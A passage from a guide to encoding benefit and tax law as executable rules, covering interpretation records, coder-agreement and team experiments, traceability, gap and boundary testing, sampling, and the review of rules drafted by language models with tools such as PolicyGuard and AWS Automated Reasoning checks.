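The household rule consists mostly of numbers. Suppose it also included the sentence "The agency may disregard savings that a household cannot reasonably use." Somebody would have to weigh a family's circumstances to apply the word "reasonably", and "may" gives the agency a choice even when the household cannot reasonably use the savings. The engine can still do the arithmetic. When savings exceed 10,000 euros, it should prompt a caseworker to decide whether the household can reasonably use the money and, if not, whether the agency will disregard it. The caseworker enters each answer with reasons.

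Replacing "reasonably" with a condition the engine can check, such as savings being locked away for at least twelve months, would remove a judgement that the law requires. If a court froze a family's account for three months during a divorce, the family would lose the benefit under this rule, although a caseworker might well have disregarded the money. The twelve-month figure could still be useful as guidance to caseworkers.

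Lists need similar care. If a law requires officials to consider matters "including" three examples, a form with only those three boxes misstates the law. It needs a fourth box for other matters. Florida's online benefits form, described earlier, shows what can happen when a list is too short.

### Encoding and reading back

The programmer should encode one short passage at a time. Merigoux describes a routine in which the programmer proposes a rough translation and the lawyer looks for a situation that breaks it. They revise it and repeat until the lawyer has no more objections.

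In the read-back, a domain reviewer explains the finished rule aloud using only the encoded version, while a colleague follows along in the source text and the interpretation record. The reviewer does the explaining because someone who only listens to the programmer's explanation can agree with it without understanding the rule. For the savings clause, the reviewer should say that nobody with more than 10,000 euros in savings qualifies, whatever their income. If the reviewer thinks the limit applies only to families with children, either the encoding is wrong or the notation is misleading, and the team has to fix it. The reviewer should also predict the result for the couple with savings of 12,000 euros before anyone runs the rule.

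### What three coders agreed on

An Australian experiment in late 2020 shows how differently people can encode the same text. Three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on a project about encoding legislation, converted parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip, a language with symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. They had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks.

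In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study, and could not talk to each other. The second week began with a compulsory two-hour meeting in which they wrote a shared list of key terms. They then worked alone again on three provisions about what copyright covers and when somebody infringes it. They could consult the list but not change it.

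The researchers measured how similar each pair of coders' terms were by dividing the number of shared terms by the average number of terms in the two files. If one coder used 20 terms, another used 30 and they shared five, the similarity would be five divided by 25, or 20 per cent. Average similarity was 4.27 per cent in the first week and 57.64 per cent in the second.

This measure compares the wording of terms, so two coders who called the same thing `household_income` and `income_of_household` would score zero for it. After the experiment, the researchers tidied the files by removing words such as "the", putting verbs in the present tense and correcting capital letters and faulty rule structures. This alone raised the first week's figure from 4.27 to 39.62 per cent and the second week's to 84.86 per cent. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about form.

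The coders' complete rules matched far less often. Their similarity was zero in the first week and 1.01 per cent in the second. After tidying, the figures were 16.85 and 38.72 per cent. Some of these differences were harmless, because "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same results.

The two weeks differed in more than the meeting. The second week's provisions were different and may have been easier to put into standard terms. The researchers argue that changing the provisions rules out growing familiarity with the text as an explanation, but the coders had also had a week's practice with the task. They also had the agreed list in front of them in the second week, so their use of shared terms was almost certain to rise. The study had no group that skipped the meeting, and three people are too few to generalise from. Still, two hours is little time to spend for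 files that a team can combine, and the remaining differences are more likely to concern the law.

However, coders can agree and still be wrong. One section of the Act lists matters to which regard "shall" be had, which makes considering them compulsory, but one of the three coders left out the obligation. If the other two had made the same mistake, the similarity score would have gone up. Another coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The researchers did not claim to know how many of the encoded rules were right, because only the courts can settle what the Act means.

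For the household team, this suggests agreeing on vocabulary first and then having two people interpret the difficult clauses separately. If both use the same word for savings but only one applies the limit to everybody, they have found the ambiguity. They might have missed it if the team had also agreed on what the clauses meant beforehand.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a legal expert to a team prevents errors. They asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and the legal experts were second- or third-year law students with some professional experience.

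The excerpt covered three kinds of debt that usually survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". The three kinds are independent, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan needs advice on each. Courts agree on this structure, which makes it the sort of law many scholars consider safe to automate.

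Only two of the fifteen tools had the correct structure, one from a pair of computer scientists and the other from a team with a legal expert. The other thirteen gave wrong or incomplete advice, including five of the six from teams with a legal expert. Having an expert on the team therefore didn't guarantee a correct tool, but one success in six against one in nine is far too little data to show whether the experts helped.

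The two kinds of team made different mistakes. Computer scientists working without a lawyer tended to misread the statute. Several thought that people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right, but took it to be what the text meant. In the mixed teams, the legal experts made no false statements when they discussed the law directly, but much of what they knew never reached the code. They usually wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for the programmer to work from. One outline left it unclear whether a "yes" should lead to the next question or end the session. One flowchart stopped as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, so that user would never have learned about student loans.

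In half of the mixed teams, the legal expert took no part in testing. One told a programmer who was checking the software that "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that". Another pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, but the programmer blamed the outline and the team changed nothing.

None of the nine teams without a lawyer recognised that "undue hardship" was legally ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase to the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one ignored it and treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six legal experts saw the ambiguity, and one referred users to a lawyer. The other five thought that software needed sharp categories and made the courts' tests stricter than they are. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. These experts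 made the same mistake as someone who replaces "reasonably" with twelve months.

Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases. None of the six legal experts were, though four would have put their tool on a public advice website.

The participants were students or recent graduates. The teams spent about three hours on average on the session, including a practice task, and did not have to write formal tests. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of non-profit projects and hackathons, and warn against applying the results to organisations with large budgets and long schedules. A tax office with experienced staff would surely do better than thirteen failures in fifteen. But experience within one profession may not help people explain their work to another. An agency where lawyers hand over a specification and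 leave the testing to IT organises its work much like the unsuccessful mixed teams did.

### The case for pair programming

In ordinary pair programming, two programmers share a screen, and one reviews each line as the other types it. In Catala's version, the reviewer is a lawyer. According to Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University's interview, the programmers code nothing without the legal expert's approval. Since the law and the code appear together, the lawyer can check each line of code directly against the law, without an intermediate outline.

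Pair programming is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers to encode about 15 per cent of the US tax section on home sales. At that pace, the whole section would take more than fifty hours, although they expect the rest to be easier. An agency would have to pay at least two specialists for all that time.

There is little evidence that the method works. It comes mainly from the interviews in the French administration and the designers' own experience, and the designers have not compared the method with another way of working on the same law. In the interview, Merigoux puts the method's fidelity to the law as high as 99 per cent but cites no study that measured it, so the figure is not reliable enough to plan on.

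In the bankruptcy experiment, five of the six teams with a lawyer failed. Those teams mostly divided the work, with the lawyer interpreting and the programmer coding, so their failure doesn't necessarily contradict Catala's case for pairing the two. The successful mixed team came closer to pairing. Its legal expert read court decisions aloud, returned to the statute several times and asked what each program file did. By the end, the expert was writing instructions in "if" and "else" form, and the team's tool assembled separate advice for each debt.

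That was only one team, and talking at length was not enough by itself. In another team, the legal expert spent more than twenty minutes explaining the statute and the courts' tests to the programmer, but their tool still had the wrong structure. That expert also saw no need to help check the software. A plausible explanation for both results is that a lawyer has to understand the law, follow how the code represents it, and then check what the code does. Sitting beside a programmer makes this easier but doesn't ensure it.

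A better experiment would give teams of practising lawyers and programmers the same statute and randomly assign each team one of three ways of working. In the first, the lawyer would give the programmer a written specification. In the second, the lawyer would also read the finished rules back. In the third, the two would work together with the law and the code side by side. Independent lawyers would agree beforehand on the right results for a set of test cases, and the researchers would record the hours each team spent. If the read-back caught most of the errors, agencies could do without full pairing. Until such a test is run, an agency could reserve pairing for clauses with exceptions or cross-references and use written specifications for simple thresholds, with a lawyer reading back every finished rule.

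## Checking encoded rules for errors and gaps

Reviewers who read a rule back aloud check one passage at a time, so they can miss a provision that was never encoded or a combination of circumstances nobody considered. A team can look for these errors with six checks. The early ones need little more than the source text and a readable version of the rules, while the later ones need a working engine and data about households.

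| Check | Errors it is good at exposing | What a domain reviewer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each rule to its source and each provision to a rule | Rules without legal authority, forgotten provisions | All of it, if the rules are readable |
| Look for missing and conflicting combinations | Gaps and contradictions | All of it for a small table; large tables need software |
| Write expected results before seeing the engine's | Misreadings of the law | All of it |
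| Test just either side of every limit | Wrong numbers and comparisons | Choose the tests, and run them if the engine has a test screen |
| Compare with an independent implementation | Mistakes that only one team made | Build a second version in a spreadsheet, if the rule is short |
| Run past cases | Errors that affect many real people | Judge the differences after a programmer has produced them |

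### Tracing rules and provisions in both directions

Traceability means that a reviewer can follow a documented link from each encoded rule to the provision that justifies it, and from each provision to whatever carries it out. A reviewer who starts from the rules can find those that no law supports, such as Colorado's asset limits for cancer patients, while one who starts from the law can find provisions that never reached the software. One such provision was the Australian amendment from "must" to "may" that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. A reviewer looking for the rule that matched the amended section would have found only the old rule.

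Suppose the household benefit law also contains the sentence about savings that a household cannot reasonably use, and a programmer has added a rule of their own about bank accounts. The trace might look like this:

| Source text | Encoded rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "monthly income is below 1,500 euros" | General rule, first condition | Match |
| "below 2,000 euros and it includes a child under six or a person over 65" | General rule, second condition | Error: the encoded age limit is five |
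| "unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros" | Savings exception | Match, on the reading in the interpretation record |
| "The agency may disregard savings that a household cannot reasonably use" | None | A caseworker has to decide this; check that the engine asks |
| None found | Refuse a household that has no bank account | Find a legal basis or remove the rule |

A provision doesn't always need an encoded rule, but somebody has to be responsible for carrying it out.

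A reviewer can do part of this check without seeing any code, by going through an application form and asking which provision makes each question necessary. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) audited a Pennsylvania website that predicts whether people qualify for benefits, after the state refused to give them the source code. Users who inquired about cash assistance were asked whether female household members between the ages of ten and sixty had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. The researchers found no requirement in the cash assistance manual that explained the question.

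Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) shows how hard it is to reconstruct the links between rules, their sources and code later. Australia's employment department commissioned this review of the system that had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. The reviewers tried to match 368 business rules with the law or policy behind them and with the code. They rated only 83 as fully met, meaning the rule had a clear basis and worked as specified. Another 192 were partially met and 62 were not met. For the other 31, the reviewers found no documents or code that settled the question.

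These counts are rough. Deloitte acknowledges that the matching was partly subjective. It used a language model for some of the work on the code, and it reissued the report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations. The "not met" category also combines rules that have no legal support with rules that are missing from the software, and these two problems need opposite fixes. But the department could not produce a better account of its own system. Staff who wanted to know why the software had penalised somebody had to work backwards from the code and the case records.

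*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022), the slides for a talk, lists among its difficulties that a single article of law may correspond to several rules in different parts of a program. The French family benefits fund runs 6.9 million lines of code in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Tracing the law through a system that large takes a team, so it is more practical to record each link between law and code when writing the rule.

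An encoded rule can match the source text exactly and still be wrong if the source text contains a mistake. While encoding French housing benefits, the Catala team found an executive order that gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 and lacked a table of figures. A reviewer who only checked that the encoded numbers matched the order would have missed the wrong amount. The government corrected the order in July 2022.

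### Listing the combinations

The household rule depends on which of three income bands the household falls in, whether it includes a child under six or a person over 65, and whether its savings exceed 10,000 euros. There are therefore 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The last two columns show the results under the two readings of the savings clause, in which the limit applies either to every household or only to those covered by the second half of the sentence.

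| | Monthly income (euros) | Young child or older person | Savings over 10,000 | Limit covers everyone | Limit covers second half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1,500 | Yes | No | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 2 | Under 1,500 | No | No | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 3 | Under 1,500 | Yes | Yes | Refused | Qualifies |
| 4 | Under 1,500 | No | Yes | Refused | Qualifies |
| 5 | 1,500 to under 2,000 | Yes | No | Qualifies | Qualifies |
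| 6 | 1,500 to under 2,000 | No | No | Refused | Refused |
| 7 | 1,500 to under 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| 8 | 1,500 to under 2,000 | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| 9 | 2,000 or more | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| 10 | 2,000 or more | No | No | Refused | Refused |
| 11 | 2,000 or more | Yes | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| 12 | 2,000 or more | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |

Three combinations qualify if the limit covers everyone, and five if it covers only the second half. The two readings give different results only in rows 3 and 4. The childless couple with an income of 1,200 euros and savings of 12,000 belongs in row 4, and the same couple with a baby would be in row 3. A team that tested only the other ten rows could get every result right and still have the wrong reading.

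A lawyer can fill in such a table in a few minutes without knowing how the engine works. But each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so adding ten would turn these 12 rows into 12,288.

### What automated checks prove

Software can search large tables for gaps and overlaps. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) calls a table complete if every possible combination of inputs matches at least one row. Two rows overlap if some combination matches both.

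Their method treats the table as a drawing. If income runs along the bottom and savings up the side, each row of a two-column table covers a rectangle. An uncovered area means a row is missing, and an area covered by more than one rectangle means rows overlap. The software sweeps a line across the drawing, stops wherever a rectangle begins or ends, and checks which rectangles the line touches. Each further column adds a dimension, but the procedure stays the same. In the researchers' small lending example, two rows overlapped where the income and the loan were both between 500 and 1,000, and no row matched an income of 200 with a loan of 2,000.

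Calvanese and colleagues tried this on nine tables of roughly 500 to 1,500 rows, derived from real loan data, after planting errors in a tenth of the rows. The slowest search took 31 seconds. For one table of 1,492 rows, their program listed 812 sets of overlapping rows, which a patient reviewer might get through. A program that imitated the output of a commercial editor listed 23,115, partly because it reported the same overlaps repeatedly.

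A clean result from such a search is stronger than any number of successful tests, because it covers every household whose values the table's author declared possible, including households nobody thought to test. If the table allows only numbers for savings, the result doesn't cover a family that leaves that question blank.

More importantly, the proof doesn't check the table against the source text. Calvanese and colleagues define a "correct" table as one whose entries are all permitted values, whose rows are as complete as its author declared, and whose overlaps follow the hit policy. Each reading of the savings clause produces a complete table without overlaps, so both tables pass, although at most one is right. A table that swapped "qualifies" and "refused" in every row would also pass.

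The same limit applies to CUTECat (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024), a tool that finds gaps and conflicts in whole Catala programs. CUTECat runs the program on one case and records the conditions that led to the result. For the family with an income of 1,800 euros, a four-year-old and 3,000 euros in savings, these would include "income below 2,000" and "child under six". It then reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to find a household that fits the new set. It runs the program on that household and repeats the process until it has tried every route through the program. It reports any household for which two exceptions apply at once or no rule applies.

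To test CUTECat, Goutagny and colleagues planted errors in 20 copies of a program for French housing benefits. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second each on average. The test covered only errors made by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions, and the researchers had confirmed by hand that each change produced a gap or a conflict. They planted no wrong amounts or misread clauses, and they list mistaken interpretation as a separate source of bugs.

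In the full rules for rented homes, the tool also found a real conflict that Merigoux had earlier identified by hand. The law has separate rules for people who share a flat and people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to somebody who shares a bedroom with roommates. The French authorities considered the case unlikely and gave no ruling. Software can generate such a case in seconds, but only somebody with legal authority can decide what the tenant should receive.

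Domain reviewers can also help by ruling out impossible cases. CUTECat generated some households that lived overseas in housing zone 3, although as far as the researchers knew, all overseas territories are in zone 2. Once an expert points this out, a programmer can tell the tool to stop generating such households.

### Writing the expected result first

Somebody who knows the law has to supply the expected result for each test case. Merigoux found that several parts of the French administration relied mainly on test cases for validation. Test cases suit lawyers, who are trained largely to apply law to particular facts, and they don't require anyone to read code.

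The reviewer should write down each expected result before running the engine. Someone who has already seen "does not qualify" on the screen will tend to look for reasons why that is right, and in a complicated case can usually find one. A dated sheet also prevents the team from quietly changing its expectations to match the output. For the household in row 4, an entry might read: "Couple, no children, both aged 40, income 1,200 euros, savings 12,000 euros. Does not qualify. Final clause, as decided on 12 May 2026." The entry includes the reason because an engine can reach the right result for the wrong reason. If this couple's income were 2,500 euros, a correct refusal would not show whether the engine applies the savings limit correctly.

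Expected results should come from the source text and the interpretation record, because the programmer's specification may contain the same mistake as the program. If two specialists fill in the expected results separately, their disagreements may reveal ambiguities the team missed.

Merigoux acknowledges in his slides that test cases work well for ordinary situations but much less well for exceptions. The French income tax program has thousands of input variables, and a lawyer has to work out each expected result by hand. Merigoux repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 observation that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Lawyers who cannot read the code also have to guess where it might be wrong, which they do not learn to do in law school.

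Even when software generates the test cases, experts still have to determine the expected results. CUTECat produced 186,390 tests for the rented-housing rules in under seven hours. If a lawyer needed five minutes to determine each expected result, the whole set would take more than 15,000 hours, or almost ten years of full-time work. Experts therefore have to choose which cases to check. The best ones are usually those that give different results under two readings of a rule, trigger an exception or lie at a limit.

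### Testing the boundaries

All 12 combinations can give the right result while the rule still contains the wrong age limit. If the tester uses a four-year-old whenever the table calls for a young child, an engine that applies "under five" will pass every time. To catch such errors, the reviewer tests values immediately on either side of each limit:

| Limit | Other facts | Should qualify | Should not qualify |
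|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 1,500 euros | No young child or older person, savings 3,000 | 1,499.99 | 1,500.00 |
| Income below 2,000 euros | Child aged four, savings 3,000 | 1,999.99 | 2,000.00 |
| Savings not above 10,000 euros | Child aged four, income 1,800 | 10,000.00 | 10,000.01 |
| Child under six | Nobody over 65, income 1,800, savings 3,000 | Sixth birthday tomorrow | Sixth birthday today |

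If both results in a row are right, the engine's limit lies between the two values, assuming it applies only one limit there. The tests at exactly 1,500, 2,000 and 10,000 euros also show whether the programmer confused "below" with "at most". The incomes one cent lower can expose rounding. An engine that rounds income to whole euros would turn 1,499.99 into 1,500 and refuse a household that qualifies.

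The other facts need as much care as the value at the limit. A household with a four-year-old and an income of 1,500 euros qualifies through the second half of the rule, so it cannot test the first limit. A five-year-old in a household with an income of 1,200 euros would not reveal the "under five" error, because a household with that income qualifies without a young child. The savings test uses an income of 1,800 euros because both readings of the savings clause then give the same answer. With an income of 1,200 euros, a wrong result could come from either a wrong number or a different reading.

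The limit for older people has no row because the agency must first decide whether someone aged 65 and a half is "over 65". Once a lawyer records that decision, the reviewer can add tests for the day before the relevant birthday and the birthday itself.

Reviewers who choose their own test values may avoid these. Goutagny and colleagues observe that for an amount above 10,000 dollars, lawyers would tend to choose 11,000, while a solver might choose 10,000.01. They made CUTECat prefer round numbers so that people could check the results more easily, and 87 per cent of the tests in one set used only multiples of 100. But suppose a programmer had typed 10,500 instead of 10,000 as the household savings limit. A family with savings of 11,000 euros would still be correctly refused, and only a value between the two limits, such as 10,000.01, would expose the mistake. Round numbers are fine for checking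 a calculation by hand, but each limit also needs to be tested with a pair of values close to it, even if they are awkward to work with.

### Comparing independent implementations

A team can also find errors by having a second person encode the same law without seeing the first version, then running both programs on the same cases and investigating every difference. For the household rule, a benefits specialist could write the second version as a spreadsheet formula in an hour. Larger laws take much longer. The Catala version of French housing benefits took 50 hours of pair programming and 120 hours of legal research and other programming, or one and a half to two months of one person's work in total.

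Escher and Banovic used this method in Pennsylvania. They built 68,983 realistic test households, mainly from census data, and wrote a script that entered each one on the state's website. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science encoded the eligibility rules from the statutes and manuals. The website classed every test household as ineligible for subsidised child care, but under the researcher's strictest reading of the rules, 3,198 of them, or 4.6 per cent, appeared to be eligible. The site also made the opposite mistake, predicting free or cheaper school meals for 939 households that the researchers' program classed as ineligible. One was a family of five with an income of 828,500 dollars, and the limit for that family was 55,815.

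These were informal predictions, not decisions, but people who read that they don't qualify may well not apply. Such errors are also hard to discover from complaints, because each family sees only its own result and the site doesn't record it.

A difference between two programs shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Escher and Banovic treat their own program as the correct answer because, they say, the rules they chose allow only one interpretation. But they wrote two versions of the child care rules, depending on whether an unemployed parent who might find work counts, and the broader version found 4,641 eligible households. The website found none, which is wrong under either version, but the choice of version would matter if the two programs had differed by only a few hundred households.

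Agreement is even weaker evidence if both teams worked from the same specification or are likely to misread the law in the same way. In the bankruptcy experiment, none of the nine teams without a lawyer saw that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, so comparing their tools would not have revealed the ambiguity.

Comparing two programs' results can miss errors that reading the code reveals. After encoding the family benefit in Catala, Merigoux and colleagues ran test cases through their program and the government's official online simulator and found no discrepancy. They could not compare cases involving a child in the care of social services, because the simulator did not handle them. They then read the simulator's source code, which was public as part of OpenFisca. The family benefits file was only 365 lines long, and by inspecting it closely they found that it wrongly applied an income cap to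 overseas families with one child, contradicting article L755-12 of the Social Security Code. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the program after the team reported the error.

The team presumably didn't test an overseas family with one child and an income above the cap. A table of every combination of location, number of children (one or more than one) and income (below or above the cap) would have included that family. The table would have only eight rows, one of which contains the error.

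### Running past cases and drawing samples

Running past cases through a rule shows how it treats the people who actually apply. Suppose the household agency decided 20,000 applications by hand last year and now runs them through its new engine. If the engine wrongly uses "under five" and this affects 1 per cent of applicants, it will refuse about 200 families that caseworkers approved. The computer compares the two sets of decisions, so people need to look only at the cases where they differ. A reviewer who sorts these cases by the age of the youngest child will probably see the pattern at once.

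The comparison misses any mistake that the earlier decisions also contain. If an agency's old and new engines both mistakenly use "under five", it will find no differences. Past cases also leave out people who never applied, perhaps because a website told them not to. Past cases are therefore a poor substitute for expected results, although they are very useful for showing how many people a known error affects.

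Many organisations check a random sample of decisions instead. If an error affects a proportion *p* of cases, the probability that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error that affects 1 per cent of cases and a sample of 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. More than a third of such samples would contain no affected cases, so a reviewer could not find the error in them. Raising the probability to 95 per cent takes a sample of about 300.

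These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every affected case they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding the error in a sample of 100 falls to about 39 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 600 cases. Reviewers may recognise fewer than half when the file looks tidy and the screen shows "child under five: no".

Serious errors can also be much rarer than 1 per cent. Deloitte describes three sets of defects in the Australian system, separate from the unlawful cancellations, that affected at least 1,326 people. The system was processing more than 640,000 cases a month. Even if all 1,326 had fallen in a single month, a reviewer would have needed to check more than 1,400 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, but they were spread over several years. The two oldest defects went unnoticed for more than five years. Deloitte calculates that the system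 handled over 99.9 per cent of cases without an identified error, but that figure doesn't account for undetected errors.

Random samples are still useful for estimating how often decisions go wrong for any reason, including mistyped incomes and lost documents. A reviewer looking for errors in the rule will do better to choose cases deliberately, taking a few from each of the 12 combinations and more from near the limits.

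A table of approval rates can be even more informative. The agency could take all households with incomes between 1,500 and 2,000 euros, savings below the limit and nobody over 65, and group them by the age of the youngest child. If the old and new engines both use "under five", the approval rate will drop from nearly 100 per cent for households whose youngest child is four to nearly zero for those whose youngest is five, when it should drop at six.

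## Reviewing rules drafted by language models

Programmers in the French administration phone the lawyers when a specification is unclear, but a language model drafting the same rule will often choose an interpretation without consulting anyone. Such drafts are appealing because they are quick to produce. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, put the French tax code at about 3,500 pages and say that each section takes hours to convert by hand.

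A lawyer who helps write the savings exception has to decide which households it covers, but can approve a language model's finished draft without noticing that decision. Reviewers therefore have to look for unstated choices as well as plain mistakes, in text that reads well.

### How PolicyGuard turns a policy into rules

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) describe a system from Fujitsu's research arm in India that checks contracts against a company's policies. They tried it on non-disclosure agreements, in which one business promises to keep another's information secret. The company had a playbook of terms it would and wouldn't accept.

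A language model splits the playbook into self-contained pieces and writes a rule card for each. The card records the issue, the company's position, how serious a breach would be, and a sentence in controlled language defining a breach. The model rewrites that sentence to cover the effect of a contract clause rather than its exact wording. It then translates the card into a logical formula and writes a true-or-false question for each statement in the formula.

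One rule concerns contracts that treat almost everything as confidential, which is a burden for whoever receives the information. It has five questions:

1. Does the definition of confidential information include written material?
2. Must written material carry a confidentiality mark?
3. Does the definition include spoken information?
4. Must somebody confirm spoken information in writing?
5. Does the contract waive marking altogether?

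The formula reports a breach if the answer is yes to question 1 and no to question 2, yes to 3 and no to 4, or yes to 5. Suppose a contract covers documents and conversations and requires a stamp on documents, but doesn't mention confirming conversations. The answers are yes, yes, yes, no, no, which meets the second condition, so the system flags the contract. A language model answers the questions and cites its evidence from the contract. A solver then applies the formula, and the same answers always give the same result.

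The model added the fifth question during the rewriting step, because a contract that waives marking raises the same concern as one that never mentions it. The addition seems sensible, but it extends the company's policy. If the rule were based on legislation, the addition would belong in the interpretation record. A reviewer who sees only the final card can't tell which conditions came from the policy, but comparing it with the version before rewriting would show this.

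To test each rule, the developers rewrite an acceptable passage so that it breaks the policy, and they check the label by hand. If the rule fails to flag the rewritten passage, a language model repairs the formula or the question. This test finds rules that miss breaches, but a rule that flagged every contract would also pass, so a reviewer should test it on some acceptable passages too.

### What 93.4 per cent accuracy means

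Malik and colleagues tested 95 guidelines on five real contracts, which gave the company's legal team 475 decisions to verify. PolicyGuard agreed with the lawyers on 93.4 per cent of them. Most of the decisions were "compliant", which makes high agreement easier to reach. The paper's text gives the compliant share as roughly 70 per cent, but its results table implies 86.5 per cent, or 411 of 475. The table is probably right, since one contract breached only five of the 95 guidelines. If so, a program that always answered "compliant" would score 86.5 per cent without finding any breaches.

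F1 is more informative here. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are breaches, with recall, the share of real breaches that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the first contract, precision was 83.8 per cent and recall 86.9 per cent, for an F1 of 85.3. The average F1 over the five contracts was 73.7. The published rates correspond to roughly 54 of the 64 breaches found and 20 false alarms. On the contract with only five breaches, fewer than half of the flags were correct.

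The same language model, GPT-4.1, did much worse when it received the guideline and the contract and had to decide in one step. Its best F1 was 42.9, mainly because it flagged too many acceptable clauses. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models narrowed the gap. On a subset of 160 decisions, PolicyGuard running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.1 per cent accuracy, against 85.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 working directly from the policy text, a difference of about three decisions. Both of those models are now old too, and a current one might well match PolicyGuard without any formal rules.

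It would still leave the lawyers with no rule to read or correct, and giving them one seems a better reason than accuracy for using a system like PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard also gave the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97.0 per cent of decisions. Its formula is fixed, but a language model still supplies the facts in every case.

### Three kinds of correction

Malik and colleagues describe three occasions on which legal experts disagreed with the system. The household benefit could produce the same three problems.

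| Problem | What happened in PolicyGuard | Household equivalent | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong question | A question asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", a time limit nobody intended | The system asks whether a child was under six on the application date, but the law means the month of payment | The question only |
| Wrong combination | Every answer was right, but the formula combined them too broadly | The savings limit covers only families with young children or older people, but the agency's lawyer decided that it covers everyone | The formula, followed by tests on several kinds of case |
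| Justified exception | The rule worked as intended, but lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that contract | A court has frozen a family's savings, and a caseworker uses a legal power to disregard them | Nothing in the rule; record the exception |

A reviewer can usually tell where the problem lies by reading the answers first. If an answer is wrong, either the question or the model's reading of the document is wrong. If every answer is right but the result still contradicts the policy, the formula is wrong. If the result follows the policy but makes no sense in this case, the reviewer may have found an exception.

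The order matters because the wrong repair can do damage. If the lawyers had narrowed the rule in the third case, it might have missed the same clause in a contract where it mattered. But an "exception" that reviewers grant every week is probably a missing condition. The developers chose these examples to illustrate their own system, and the examples don't show how many faulty rules the lawyers approved.

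### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool that compares chatbot answers with a company's written rules. An employer could use it to check what a chatbot tells staff about parental leave. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the tool returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the employer's own software must handle wrong answers.

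The customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters. The tool extracts variables, such as months of service, and if-then rules, such as "if the loan is above 500,000, a co-signer is required". The customer edits a draft and saves numbered versions that nobody can alter. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* notes that a live application can use either the draft or a numbered version. For a compliance officer, the numbered version is safer because unapproved edits to the draft can't reach the application's users.

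The fidelity report is the most useful part for domain reviewers. It breaks the source document into numbered statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. AWS announced these links in February 2026 in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*. The report also gives two scores between 0 and 1, which measure how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. The report automates much of the two-way tracing that a reviewer would otherwise do by hand, including the search for rules with no source, which the model may have inferred.

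AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends sharing the linked source view with the document's authors, who can then check the rules "without needing to read the formal logic rules directly". This is risky because a link shows which sentence a rule came from, but not whether the rule is a correct reading of it. For example, both readings of the savings clause would link to the same words.

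The AWS guide shows how small such a difference can be. It gives "at least 12 months of continuous service" as an example of a clear condition for parental leave, but later on the same page it gives a parental leave rule as "more than 12". These are separate examples, but a draft that paired them would link the right sentence to a rule that wrongly excludes someone with exactly 12 months' service. Reviewers can catch this without programming knowledge by reading the number and comparison sign in the rule.

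The fidelity report can also be misleading in two other ways. If someone edits the rules without regenerating the report, it will describe the old rules. AWS also suggests having a language model rewrite difficult legal prose as numbered if-then statements before uploading it. The report then compares the rules with the rewritten version, not with the original text of the law. AWS tells customers to check the rewritten version against the original, and a reviewer should ask whether anyone did.

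### Generated scenarios

Reviewers can also test the extracted rules without writing test cases. The tool generates a situation that the rules allow, and the reviewer gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down with an explanation. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a situation in which a full-time employee with three months' service is eligible for leave, although the policy requires twelve.

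The fault in that example is easy to miss when reading it. "If an employee is full-time and has more than 12 months' service, the employee is eligible" sounds as if nobody else is eligible, but in formal logic it leaves everyone else's eligibility open. A lawyer would probably approve the sentence, but would immediately reject a case in which an employee with three months' service was eligible.

After a thumbs down, the tool proposes changes to the rules for the reviewer to accept. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) describes a more automated workflow, in which the system works out whatever changes would make the rules pass the customer's own tests. The tests then effectively become the specification. If every test family has savings below 10,000 euros, the rules could pass every test without including a savings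 limit.

### What the solver proves

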